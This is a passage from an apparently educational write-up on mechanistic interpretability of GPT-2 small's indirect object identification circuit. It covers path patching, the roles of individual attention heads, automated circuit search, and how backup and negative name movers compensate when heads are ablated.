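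The course's lecture, recorded by Bau Lab, did explain the freeze. It also mentioned that students could freeze the MLPs, although the paper doesn't. David Bau compared the method to an "all else being equal" thought experiment that researchers can carry out. Even so, a student asked why the heads after the sender don't change in the third run. Another asked why anyone would study a direct effect with everything else held constant. The answer was that the backward search needs to find the heads one step before the receiver, not everything that eventually affects it.

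The written notes also describe the name movers as being steered through their keys, while Wang and colleagues traced this effect through the queries. They chose the queries because the indirect object appears too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. Path patching to the queries then identified the four S-inhibition heads.

They didn't report the same sweep for the name movers' keys, but the causal mask rules out much of what those keys could contribute. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the keys at "Mary" and the first "John" are computed from text that ends before the second "John", so they can't contain information about which name will be repeated. That information has to reach the name movers through the query at END to affect which of those two positions they favor. The key at S2 could still affect how much attention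 S2 receives.

### From single links to sets of paths

Wang and colleagues' procedure tests one link at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised it to any set of paths from the input to the output. Their simplest example is a network with two layers, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\left(f_0(x)+x\right)+f_0(x)+x.$$

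The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own label produces

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\left(f_0(x_3)+x_2\right)+f_0(x_1)+x_0.$$

To test the claim that $f_1$ doesn't use the output of $f_0$, a student sets $x_3$ to the corrupted input and the other three inputs to the clean one. If the claim is right, the output won't change. The student doesn't need to freeze anything, because every path has its own copy of the components it passes through. In the toy case there are two copies of the sender, and corrupting only the one that feeds the receiver directly gives 2, as before.

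To test a hypothesis about which paths matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt all the others, measure how much the output changes on each example, and average the sizes of these changes. They divide this average by the change from a baseline in which none of the paths under study matter, then subtract the ratio from one to get the proportion explained. Taking the absolute change on each example prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling, which can happen when researchers compare only average scores.

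They tried this on the induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They started with the textbook circuit, in which only the key depends on a first-layer head, and added paths in stages:

| Paths that count as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The textbook circuit | 28.2% |
| Also other first-layer heads reading the same token, or the token before it for the key | 48.6% |
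| Also a window of three recent tokens for the query and key | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let head 1.5 repeat earlier tokens without a match | 73.5% |

The textbook circuit can still be right despite the low starting figure, because the measure covers the loss on every token of ordinary web text, where induction heads may also do other things. Head 1.5, for example, makes the model more likely to predict some earlier tokens again, whether or not the preceding token matches. The three-token window reflects another first-layer head, 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens and helps the model match longer strings.

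A high proportion explained doesn't show that a hypothesis is complete either. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that determine the output by majority vote. A hypothesis that includes just over half of them would explain 100%, even though the rest also contribute to the vote.

The copies also make the general method take a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, and a path can go through each layer or skip it, so there are about 17 million paths before counting individual heads. *How To Do Patching Fast* points out that edge patching can test many, but not all, of the same hypotheses with much less compute. Suppose a hypothesis includes the paths 0.0 → MLP 0 → 1.0 and 0.1 → MLP 0 → 1.1, but not 0.0 → MLP 0 → 1.1 or 0.1 → MLP 0 → 1.0. Testing it requires two different outputs from MLP 0 in the same run, one for each later head,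 and edge patching provides only one.

### Automating the search

Students who have written the four runs once may want a program to choose the senders and receivers. Barez and colleagues describe ACDC, a 2023 method that starts at the output and patches one edge at a time. If the score changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and moves on to the edges that feed it. The speaker in the Northeastern lecture said that there was no theory for choosing the threshold and that one had to find it by experiment.

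In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) set the threshold from the spread of the effects, so a head counts only if its effect stands out by a chosen number of standard deviations. Before path patching, they also pruned unpromising heads so that there were fewer to test. One of their pruning methods gives low scores to heads whose activations barely differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. Pruning shrank the search by 56% on average and cut computation by 60% to 93%. They still needed path patching, because pruning alone left larger circuits at the same performance.

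Even a perfect set of edges leaves some ambiguity about paths. In Wang and colleagues' fourth run, everything after the receiver recomputes, so the score includes all the routes from the receiver to the output. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate a single path all the way from the input to the logits. They pass along only the change in each component's output. For components $a$ and $b$ on the path, with $x$ for the clean inputs and $x'$ for the corrupted one,

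$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a)-f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b+\Delta_a)-f_b(x_b),$$

and so on up to the logits. In the toy case, the direct path and the path through the middle head each change the receiver by −2, which adds up to the full effect of −4. But if the receiver multiplied its two inputs, each path alone would change it by −4, and so would both together. Path scores therefore can't always be added up.

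To avoid trying every path, Brunello and colleagues start at the logits and extend only the partial paths whose effect is above a threshold. On IOI in GPT-2 small, their search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit and 47.6% of the edges. These figures don't count false positives, so a search that returned the whole model would score 100% on both.

On the MIB benchmark, the version with corrupted inputs scored 2.24 for circuit performance (higher is better) on IOI in GPT-2 small, while ordinary edge patching scored 2.30. On the larger Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.35 and edge patching scored 1.21. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few paths there. Because the benchmark scores edges, they had to give each edge the sum of the scores of the paths that use it. This discards the information about whole paths that the method was designed to find,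 so the comparison is weak evidence about whether that information is useful.

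## The indirect object identification circuit, head by head

Working backwards from the logits with path patching, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends to | What its output affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | END | IO | Raises the logit of IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lowers the logit of IO |
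| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies, often IO | Copies names mainly when name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Queries of the name movers |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 (5.8, 5.9) | S2 | The token after S1 | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 (0.10) | S2 | S1 | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
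| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after S1 | S1 | Keys of the induction heads |

The heads in brackets have blurrier attention patterns and mainly affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. The circuit uses 18% of the model's heads, but each at only one position, so it includes 1.1% of all pairs of head and position.

Students who want the list of heads as code can copy it from *Ioi official*, a page in the documentation for the patching library auto_circuit. The page also lists the edges between heads, but less precisely than the evidence allows. For example, it connects every induction and duplicate token head to both the keys and the values of the S-inhibition heads, so an automated search that misses some of these edges isn't necessarily wrong.

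### Name movers and their copy scores

The first sweep tested each head's direct path to the logits at END. Patching head 9.9, 9.6 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. On average, heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 put 0.59 of their attention on IO, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to.

To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated a copy score from each head's weights:

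1. Save the residual stream $x_n$ at a name token, just after MLP 0.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name.
3. Apply the final layer norm and the unembedding, and check whether the name is among the five highest logits.

The score is the proportion of $N = 1{,}000$ samples that pass:

$$\text{copy score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{name}_n \in \operatorname{top5}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(W_{OV}\,x_n)\right)\right].$$

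All three name movers score above 95%, and the average head scores below 20%. The average head is a better baseline than chance, because five random tokens would include the right name only about once in 10,000 samples.

The copy score tests only the OV circuit, so a head could score 100% without attending to a name. It also uses a simplified input, whereas in a real run a head in layer 9 reads a residual stream that includes the outputs of layers 1 to 8.

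Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation for the negative name movers with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for the average head, so they lower the logit of the name they attend to about as reliably as name movers raise it. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges the model's predictions, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

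The class names describe what heads do on IOI prompts, but most of these heads probably do other things too. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small. These networks rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, which people can often interpret. For each of the 144 heads, they looked at the ten features most closely tied to it. Those ten features were closely related to one another for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two different things. For example, ablating the backup name mover 10.2 did more damage than ablating any other head in layer 10, both when the model had to copy digits and when it had to complete web addresses.

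### S-inhibition heads and their two signals

In the second sweep, Wang and colleagues searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads attend from END to S2 with an average weight of 0.51. Patching all four paths at once made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to IO.

An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. It could pass on the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, or information about where that name first appeared, which they call the position signal. Both signals point to the same name in an ordinary prompt, so separating them requires prompts in which they point to different names.

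Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the original sentence. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on a second sentence, let everything later recompute, and measured the logit difference for the original names. If the second sentence begins "When John and Mary" and then repeats "John", for example, the token signal is still right but the position signal is inverted. They summarised the results as

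$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

Each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the second sentence uses unrelated names.

| Names in the second sentence | $S_{\text{pos}}$ | $S_{\text{tok}}$ | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
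| John, Mary, Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary, John, Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

With unrelated names in the original positions, the formula gives 2.31 + 0 = 2.31, which is 0.14 below the measured value. With the right name in the wrong position, it gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, which is 0.33 too low. The measured value is also negative in that case, so the model scores "John" higher. The position signal outweighs the token signal, which correctly marks "John" as the repeated name.

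The formula's predictions are too low in all six rows, by an average of 0.28. Adding a constant 0.28 reduces the average error to 0.10. The constant represents a small preference for the right name that doesn't depend on either signal.

### Why early heads attend to the word after S1

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of S1 without attending to S1, so they must get this information from S2, where earlier heads have written it. The third sweep therefore patched paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, which revealed four heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 to S1, as expected of heads that detect a repeated name, while heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the word after S1.

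Students often find this puzzling when they plot the patterns. In the first prompt in TransformerLens' exploratory notebook, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the word after S1 is "and", which seems unrelated to detecting a repeated name.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads. They attend to "and" because previous token heads have recorded at that position that "John" came just before it.

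To find those previous token heads, Wang and colleagues ran another sweep, into the induction heads' keys at the word after S1, and identified 4.11 and 2.2. They found no significant effect when they ran a sweep into the induction heads' queries at S2. The circuit therefore appears to use K-composition, as in the textbook induction circuit, instead of the pointer arithmetic that GPT-2's position embeddings would also allow.

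The induction heads and duplicate token heads both write directly to the residual stream that the S-inhibition heads read. They don't feed each other, although the paper's diagram can give that impression.

It is less obvious why the model uses induction heads when simpler duplicate token heads could detect the repetition. The notebook suggests that the model already had induction heads for continuing repeated text. Because these heads respond only to repeated tokens, their output also signals repetition.

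The notebook also leaves open why many of the model's other induction heads play no part, but Kissane and colleagues' results suggest an answer for head 5.1. Its induction score on repeated random text is almost as high as 5.5's, but it mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row match. With only one matching token, 5.1 scores below 0.3, while 5.5 scores about 0.7. When Kissane and colleagues shortened longer matches in real passages to a single token, 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43. In all 15 IOI templates, the token before S2 differs from the token before S1, so only the name matches. That probably explains why 5.5 is in the circuit and 5.1 isn't.

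### What the position signal encodes

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to be mostly the distance between S1 and S2. They had some evidence against absolute position, since patching in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2 changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57. They considered the signal's exact content one of the most interesting open questions.

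Kissane and colleagues instead found three features in the attention output of layer 5 whose ablation noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three responded to repeated tokens that had earlier appeared just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in "Mary and John".

They tested the idea without using the features. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from sentences that had different names, extra text at the start, and extra text between S1 and S2. They preserved only whether the repeated name came before or after "and". On a scale where 0% is the score with those outputs set to zero and 100% is the normal score, the model reached 93%. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it reached 43%.

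The first result is strong evidence against distance as the signal, because the extra text changed the distance. The second shows that "and" matters, but not that it is the whole signal, since 43% is well above zero. "Alongside" may provide part of the same signal. These tests cover only the layers with induction heads, so they don't show what the duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3 pass on.

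The signal could arise from where the induction heads attend. They attend to "and" when the subject is the first of the two names, and to whatever follows the pair, such as "went", when it is the second.

### What the authors left unverified

Wang and colleagues confirmed the early heads' attention patterns on random tokens, but ran out of time for several checks on the heads' weights. They wanted to test whether the duplicate token heads' QK circuit matches identical tokens and whether their OV circuit copies position information. For the induction heads, they had not used the weights to confirm copying and K-composition, which Elhage and colleagues had done in their two-layer model. They also had not worked out how an induction head's output becomes a position signal.

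The roles of the three blurrier heads, 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10, are the least certain. Head 5.8 gives the word after S1 less than 0.1 of its attention, and 5.9 also attends to tokens before S1. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that all three amplify the position signal by changing the S-inhibition heads' keys. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also act through those keys, but with the opposite effect.

"Interpretability in the Wild" doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, or what the MLPs contribute. Ablating any single MLP after MLP 0 has little effect, but ablating all of them together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without the later MLPs.

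### Why lists of heads differ

Wang and colleagues count 28 heads in their ICLR 2023 abstract but 26 in the version with the roster above. According to the notebook, one revision added 9.0 as a backup name mover and removed 11.3, but that swap leaves the total unchanged, so it doesn't explain the difference. Students should therefore state which version a list comes from.

The backup class is the one whose membership is most likely to vary. Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, then kept every head outside the other classes whose effect was above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. They report that the exact choice hardly affects how the circuit behaves, so a student who finds seven or nine backups hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

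Patching can also miss a whole class of heads, depending on the choice of corrupted prompt. The notebook's two prompts are identical until S2, so its patching can't detect what the previous token heads do earlier, at the word after S1. Wang and colleagues could find these heads because their corrupted prompts replaced all three names.

### When the parts form in training

If name copying develops before S-inhibition, a model should do worse than chance for a while, because "John" appears twice and "Mary" only once. *Detection Without Suppression* reports this dip in all 15 training runs it examined, across two model families.

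During the dip, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 41% of the time, although a probe at S2 detected whether a name was repeated with 99% accuracy. The probe result is weak evidence on its own, because a probe on the untrained model already reached about 89%. Patching gives better evidence. Replacing the activation at S2 with one for a name that wasn't a repeat raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip but lowered it by 4.13 after the model had recovered, so the repeated name first pushed the model towards the wrong answer and later towards the right one. The S-inhibition heads had little measurable effect during the dip, but eventually contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers.

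*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) also studies this dip in Pythia models, and tests whether it comes from a temporary imbalance between computations that develop at different times. These experiments support the division of labour that Wang and colleagues described, but they used other models, so the figure of 10.8 is not a measurement of GPT-2 small. The details can differ even within the GPT-2 family. When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but some of these don't attend to either name the way name movers do.

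### Much smaller circuits for a symbolic version

A model trained only on this task can perform it with far fewer heads. Adhikari first described such models in 2025 and published a revised account in 2026. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model must predict the other name. There are six names, so there are 60 possible inputs. The models have no MLPs or layer norm, and their residual stream has eight dimensions.

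With one layer and one head, the model narrowed the answer down to the two names in the input but gave each a probability of about one half. With two heads it was always right. One head attended to both opening names and raised both scores. The other attended to the repeated name and the unrepeated one, and wrote roughly the difference between them. If $c$ and $w$ stand for the directions of the correct and wrong names, the outputs add up to about

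$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c.$$

The match is only approximate, because the second head also raised both names a little.

In this model, the wrong name cancels out at the output. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads act earlier by steering the name movers' attention. A second model, with two layers of one head each, is closer to GPT-2 small in this respect. Adhikari found that its second-layer head used the first-layer head's output mainly through queries and keys.

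Adhikari argues that circuits in models like GPT-2 small may be more complicated because the same heads have to serve many tasks. That is plausible, but the symbolic task is also much easier, because the repeated name is always in the same place and the model doesn't have to locate it. When Adhikari removed the position embeddings and retrained the two-head model, its accuracy fell to about 70%. Every training batch contained all 60 possible inputs, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model could handle inputs outside the training set.

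## Backup heads and self-repair

In TransformerLens' exploratory notebook, head 9.9 directly contributes 2.99 of the 3.55 logit difference, so removing it should leave about 0.57. When TransformerLens' notebook sets the head's output at END to zero and lets everything after it recompute, the score is 2.92. (The notebook's text says 2.99, which is the head's direct contribution. The printed output says 2.92.)

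The later components have therefore offset most of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the final score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution. Here it is −0.63 − (−2.99) = 2.36, or 79% of what the head contributed.

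To see where the 2.36 comes from, the notebook repeats direct logit attribution on the ablated run. The contribution of the negative name mover 10.7 rises from about −1.9 to about −0.9, which adds 1 to the score. The backup name mover 10.10 adds another 0.8. Smaller changes in other heads, the MLPs and the final layer norm must account for the remaining 0.56 or so. The notebook plots only the heads, with ablated values on the horizontal axis and original values on the vertical axis, so heads that compensate lie below the diagonal. Other papers swap the axes, which puts the same heads above it.

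### Removing all three name movers

Wang and colleagues found the effect while checking whether they had missed any name movers. Most classes in their circuit have several heads, so they removed 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 together. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Two recent papers repeated the experiment. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small change, and *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software library for such experiments, found that the score rose slightly.

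| Source | Heads removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 9.9, at END only | 3.55 | 2.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | 3.56 | 5% lower |
| Gong and colleagues | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | 2.57 | Changed by 0.28 |
| *MURANO* | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | 3.484 | 3.520 |

The prompts and replacement values differ, so a student shouldn't expect to match any of these figures to the second decimal. *MURANO* correctly points out that its result doesn't show that the name movers are necessary for the answer. But the model can use a head without needing it, and the name movers' direct contributions show that they do most of the copying in an ordinary run.

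### The eight backup heads

After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching sweep to the logits. Head 10.7 now had a positive effect, and several heads that had barely mattered before were the main contributors. They named eight of these backup name movers, using the arbitrary 2% cut-off, and then looked at what each one does when the name movers are present:

| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model |
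|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to IO and copy it, much like name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to S1 and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to S2 and seems to copy it |

Only the first four look like spare name movers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 also can't have taken over from the name movers, because they are in the same layer as 9.9 and 9.6 and an earlier layer than 10.0. Removing the name movers therefore doesn't change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. Their measured effect on the score can change only through later MLPs or the final layer norm, which path patching recomputes.

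On more general text, Rushing and Nanda found cases in which backup heads move names even though nobody has removed anything.

### Dropout

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which was used to train GPT-2, causes the compensation. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, which favors networks that don't depend on any single part.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that another layer would often compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

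Dropout could still make self-repair stronger. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression, one source of self-repair, was weaker in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. But Pythia models, unlike GPT-2, also use separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Isolating it would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

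### Layer norm

The final layer norm divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. If removing a head makes the stream shorter, the layer norm divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda show that if no other component changes, the effect on a logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

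The stream tends to shrink because a head that strongly predicts the next token usually writes in a similar direction to other components that predict it.

In the notebook, $S/S'$ averages 1.042 and ranges from 1.01 to 1.07 over the eight prompts. Multiplying the 0.57 that should be left without head 9.9 by the average ratio adds only 0.02. If the ratio is applied last, after the other components have brought the score to 2.80, it adds 0.12. So layer norm explains at most about 5% of the self-repair here.

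Rushing and Nanda found that layer norm plays a larger role in other models. Averaged over many layers, it made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most, though they treat this figure as rough. Much of the difference may come from their choice of score, the logit of the correct token, which can be large. For a logit of 18, like that of "Mary" in the milk sentence, rescaling by a ratio of 1.042 adds about 0.76. The logit difference largely avoids this because the rescaling raises both names' logits.

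The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda also tested a head in that model's last layer, where only layer norm can respond to the ablation. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's output had been adding to it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the layer norm's scaling fixed during the experiment.

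### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 makes the largest single change in the notebook, and researchers understand it best. It attends to a token the model is about to repeat and lowers that token's logit, which McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression. Without head 9.9, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly by layer 10, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" less and lowers its logit by a smaller amount.

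To check in the weights that head 10.7 attends to predicted tokens, they gave it a query consisting of one token's unembedding vector, as if the model were about to predict that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the matching token got the highest attention score. The head matched far less reliably when the query was an embedding, whereas a head that simply matched similar tokens would have behaved the same way in both cases.

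To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, they removed everything else it does. They let it read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and write only in the direction that lowers each token's own logit. On ordinary web text, the restricted head kept 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions.

McDougall and colleagues then removed the name movers on IOI prompts and compared each later head's direct contribution before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). A head's share of the self-repair is

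$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}.$$

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39%. In the notebook, where only 9.9 is missing, 10.7 alone accounts for about 42% of the offset.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, reached a similar conclusion by ablating groups of heads in different combinations and fitting a model to the results. Including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers improved predictions for combinations left out of the fit more than including the interaction for either of the other two pairs of groups.

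Copy suppression also makes one negative head compensate for the loss of another. If 10.7 is ablated, the model still predicts the token strongly at layer 11, so 11.10 suppresses it more than usual. A student who ablates 10.7 alone will therefore underestimate its effect too.

### Later MLPs

An MLP can compensate in the same way as head 10.7. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ rather than $x$, and the measured self-repair is $0.7x$. They call the subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

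In several models, including GPT-2 small, they found that a few neurons in the last MLP often accounted for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where the repair was strongest. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out, so a list of the top few makes the process look simpler than it is.

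These results come from general text. For IOI, the student can extend the notebook by computing each MLP's direct contribution in the original and ablated runs. The differences will show how much of the unexplained 0.56 comes from MLPs.

### What makes the backup heads copy

Copy suppression can't explain 10.10, which raises the score by copying "Mary" more. McDougall and colleagues found that the two kinds of head react to the name movers in opposite ways:

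| Type of head | When name movers copy a name | Effect of attending to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

Removing the name movers reverses both reactions, and both reversals help "Mary".

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads respond to how strongly the model already predicts "Mary". They edited the queries of later heads by taking the change caused by removing the name movers, deleting its component along the unembedding direction for "Mary", and passing on the rest. Most backup heads still responded almost as much as before, so they must be responding to some other part of the name movers' output. Nobody has yet worked out what that part represents.

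Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads may be held back by a signal that the name has already been copied. In their account, several heads can copy a name when an earlier component has marked that one is needed. The first head to do so also writes the signal that stops the others. If that head is missing, the mark remains and a later head copies the name instead. They call the broader idea, that each layer refines the current guess, the iterative inference hypothesis.

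Researchers tested this hypothesis by giving the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backup heads then began to move names, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers also found heads that react to their own output. When they added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to that head's input, the head's direct effect got smaller.

The hypothesis doesn't fit every part of the circuit. Rushing and Nanda note that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, although they call this evidence anecdotal. An S-inhibition head also depends on a chain of particular earlier heads, which would be hard for many layers to duplicate.

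### Whether it is repair at all

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that it does in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). In their view, later components always counteract an earlier component's output in proportion to its size, and an ablation reveals this existing response rather than activating a repair mechanism.

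An ordinary ablation can't test the claim, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps. They took pairs of prompts that differ in one fact and set a component's activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the average of its values on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the original. At $\lambda = 1$ the component has its normal value, at $-1$ it has the partner's, and at 0 it no longer distinguishes between them. At each step they measured how much a later component $r$ contributes to the answer. If $r$ switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. If it always responded in proportion, the result would be a straight line,

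$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that $r$ contributes more as the earlier signal fades.

Most of the work used true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but they also tested GPT-2 small on 300 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names exchanged. They varied 9.9 and 9.6 together and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven had a reliable slope and a roughly straight response, and all seven slopes were negative:

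| Head | Role | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Not in the 2022 circuit | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

(Ahmad and colleagues list 11.6 as a backup name mover, but it isn't one of Wang and colleagues' eight.)

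Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 had no measurable slope. The response of head 11.10 was curved, apparently because that head depends on 10.7, which was also changing. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear.

The argument is convincing for head 10.7. Its slope implies that removing the name signal raises its contribution by 0.89, close to the increase of 1 in the notebook. Copy suppression also predicts that the head's response is already present before the signal is removed.

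The case is much weaker for head 10.10. Its slope implies a change of only 0.02, while the notebook finds 0.8. The two experiments measure contributions differently and remove different things. At $\lambda = 0$, a name mover still writes whatever the two prompts have in common, which may include a signal that it has copied some name. Zero ablation removes this shared output too. If 10.10 responds to such a signal, as Rushing and Nanda's account would suggest, then Ahmad and colleagues' experiment did not remove it.

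A student could test this by multiplying head 9.9's output at END by 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, and plotting the direct contribution of head 10.10 at each step. A straight line would support Ahmad and colleagues' account, while a flat stretch followed by a rise would look more like a backup switching on.

The evidence that the line is exactly straight is also limited. Ahmad and colleagues checked their fits on extra steps that lay between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve could also have passed. Whether or not "repair" is the right word, the score after an ablation still understates what the missing head was doing.

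### After an ablation with little effect

A student who removes a head and sees almost no change can't yet conclude that the head is irrelevant. The first thing to check is the head's direct logit attribution. If the head contributes a lot directly to the logits but removing it changes little, as with head 9.9, later components are compensating.

To find out which ones, the student can remove head 9.9 again while holding all later heads, MLPs and the final layer norm's scaling at their clean values. The score should then be 0.57, which is also a check on the code. The student can then let the groups recompute one at a time to see how much of the score each one restores. These amounts depend on the order, as the two figures for layer norm did, so it's worth trying more than one order.

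A head with little direct contribution is harder to judge, because a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look the same in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on the intact model can always distinguish them. The answer is to remove the suspected main heads first. These made-up scores show why all four runs are needed:

| Removed | If head X is irrelevant | If head X is a backup |
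|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| X | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Name movers | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Name movers and X | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much more removing each one matters when the name movers have already been removed. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup from the 2022 list above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Comparing each head's direct contribution before and after removing the name movers, as the notebook does, reached 97%. That figure overstates how well this simpler method works, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups in much the same way.

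Removing several heads at once can also cause damage unrelated to redundancy. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads from similar layers, chosen so that removing them disrupted the model about as much. The ranking then found the backups only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so the 94% result depends on removing the name movers in particular.

They also tested whether the backup heads they had found cause the compensation. They removed the name movers while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, and the score dropped sharply. This is a better test than deleting the backup heads because it removes only their change in behaviour and keeps what they were already contributing.

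These runs will reveal a redundant head only if the student also removes the other heads that do the same job. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, for example, both detect the repeated name at S2, and the induction heads supply much of the same information. Removing the name movers wouldn't reveal that overlap. If removing an early head along with the others that do its job still doesn't change the score, the student should report which combinations they tried.

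## What happens when the prompt template changes

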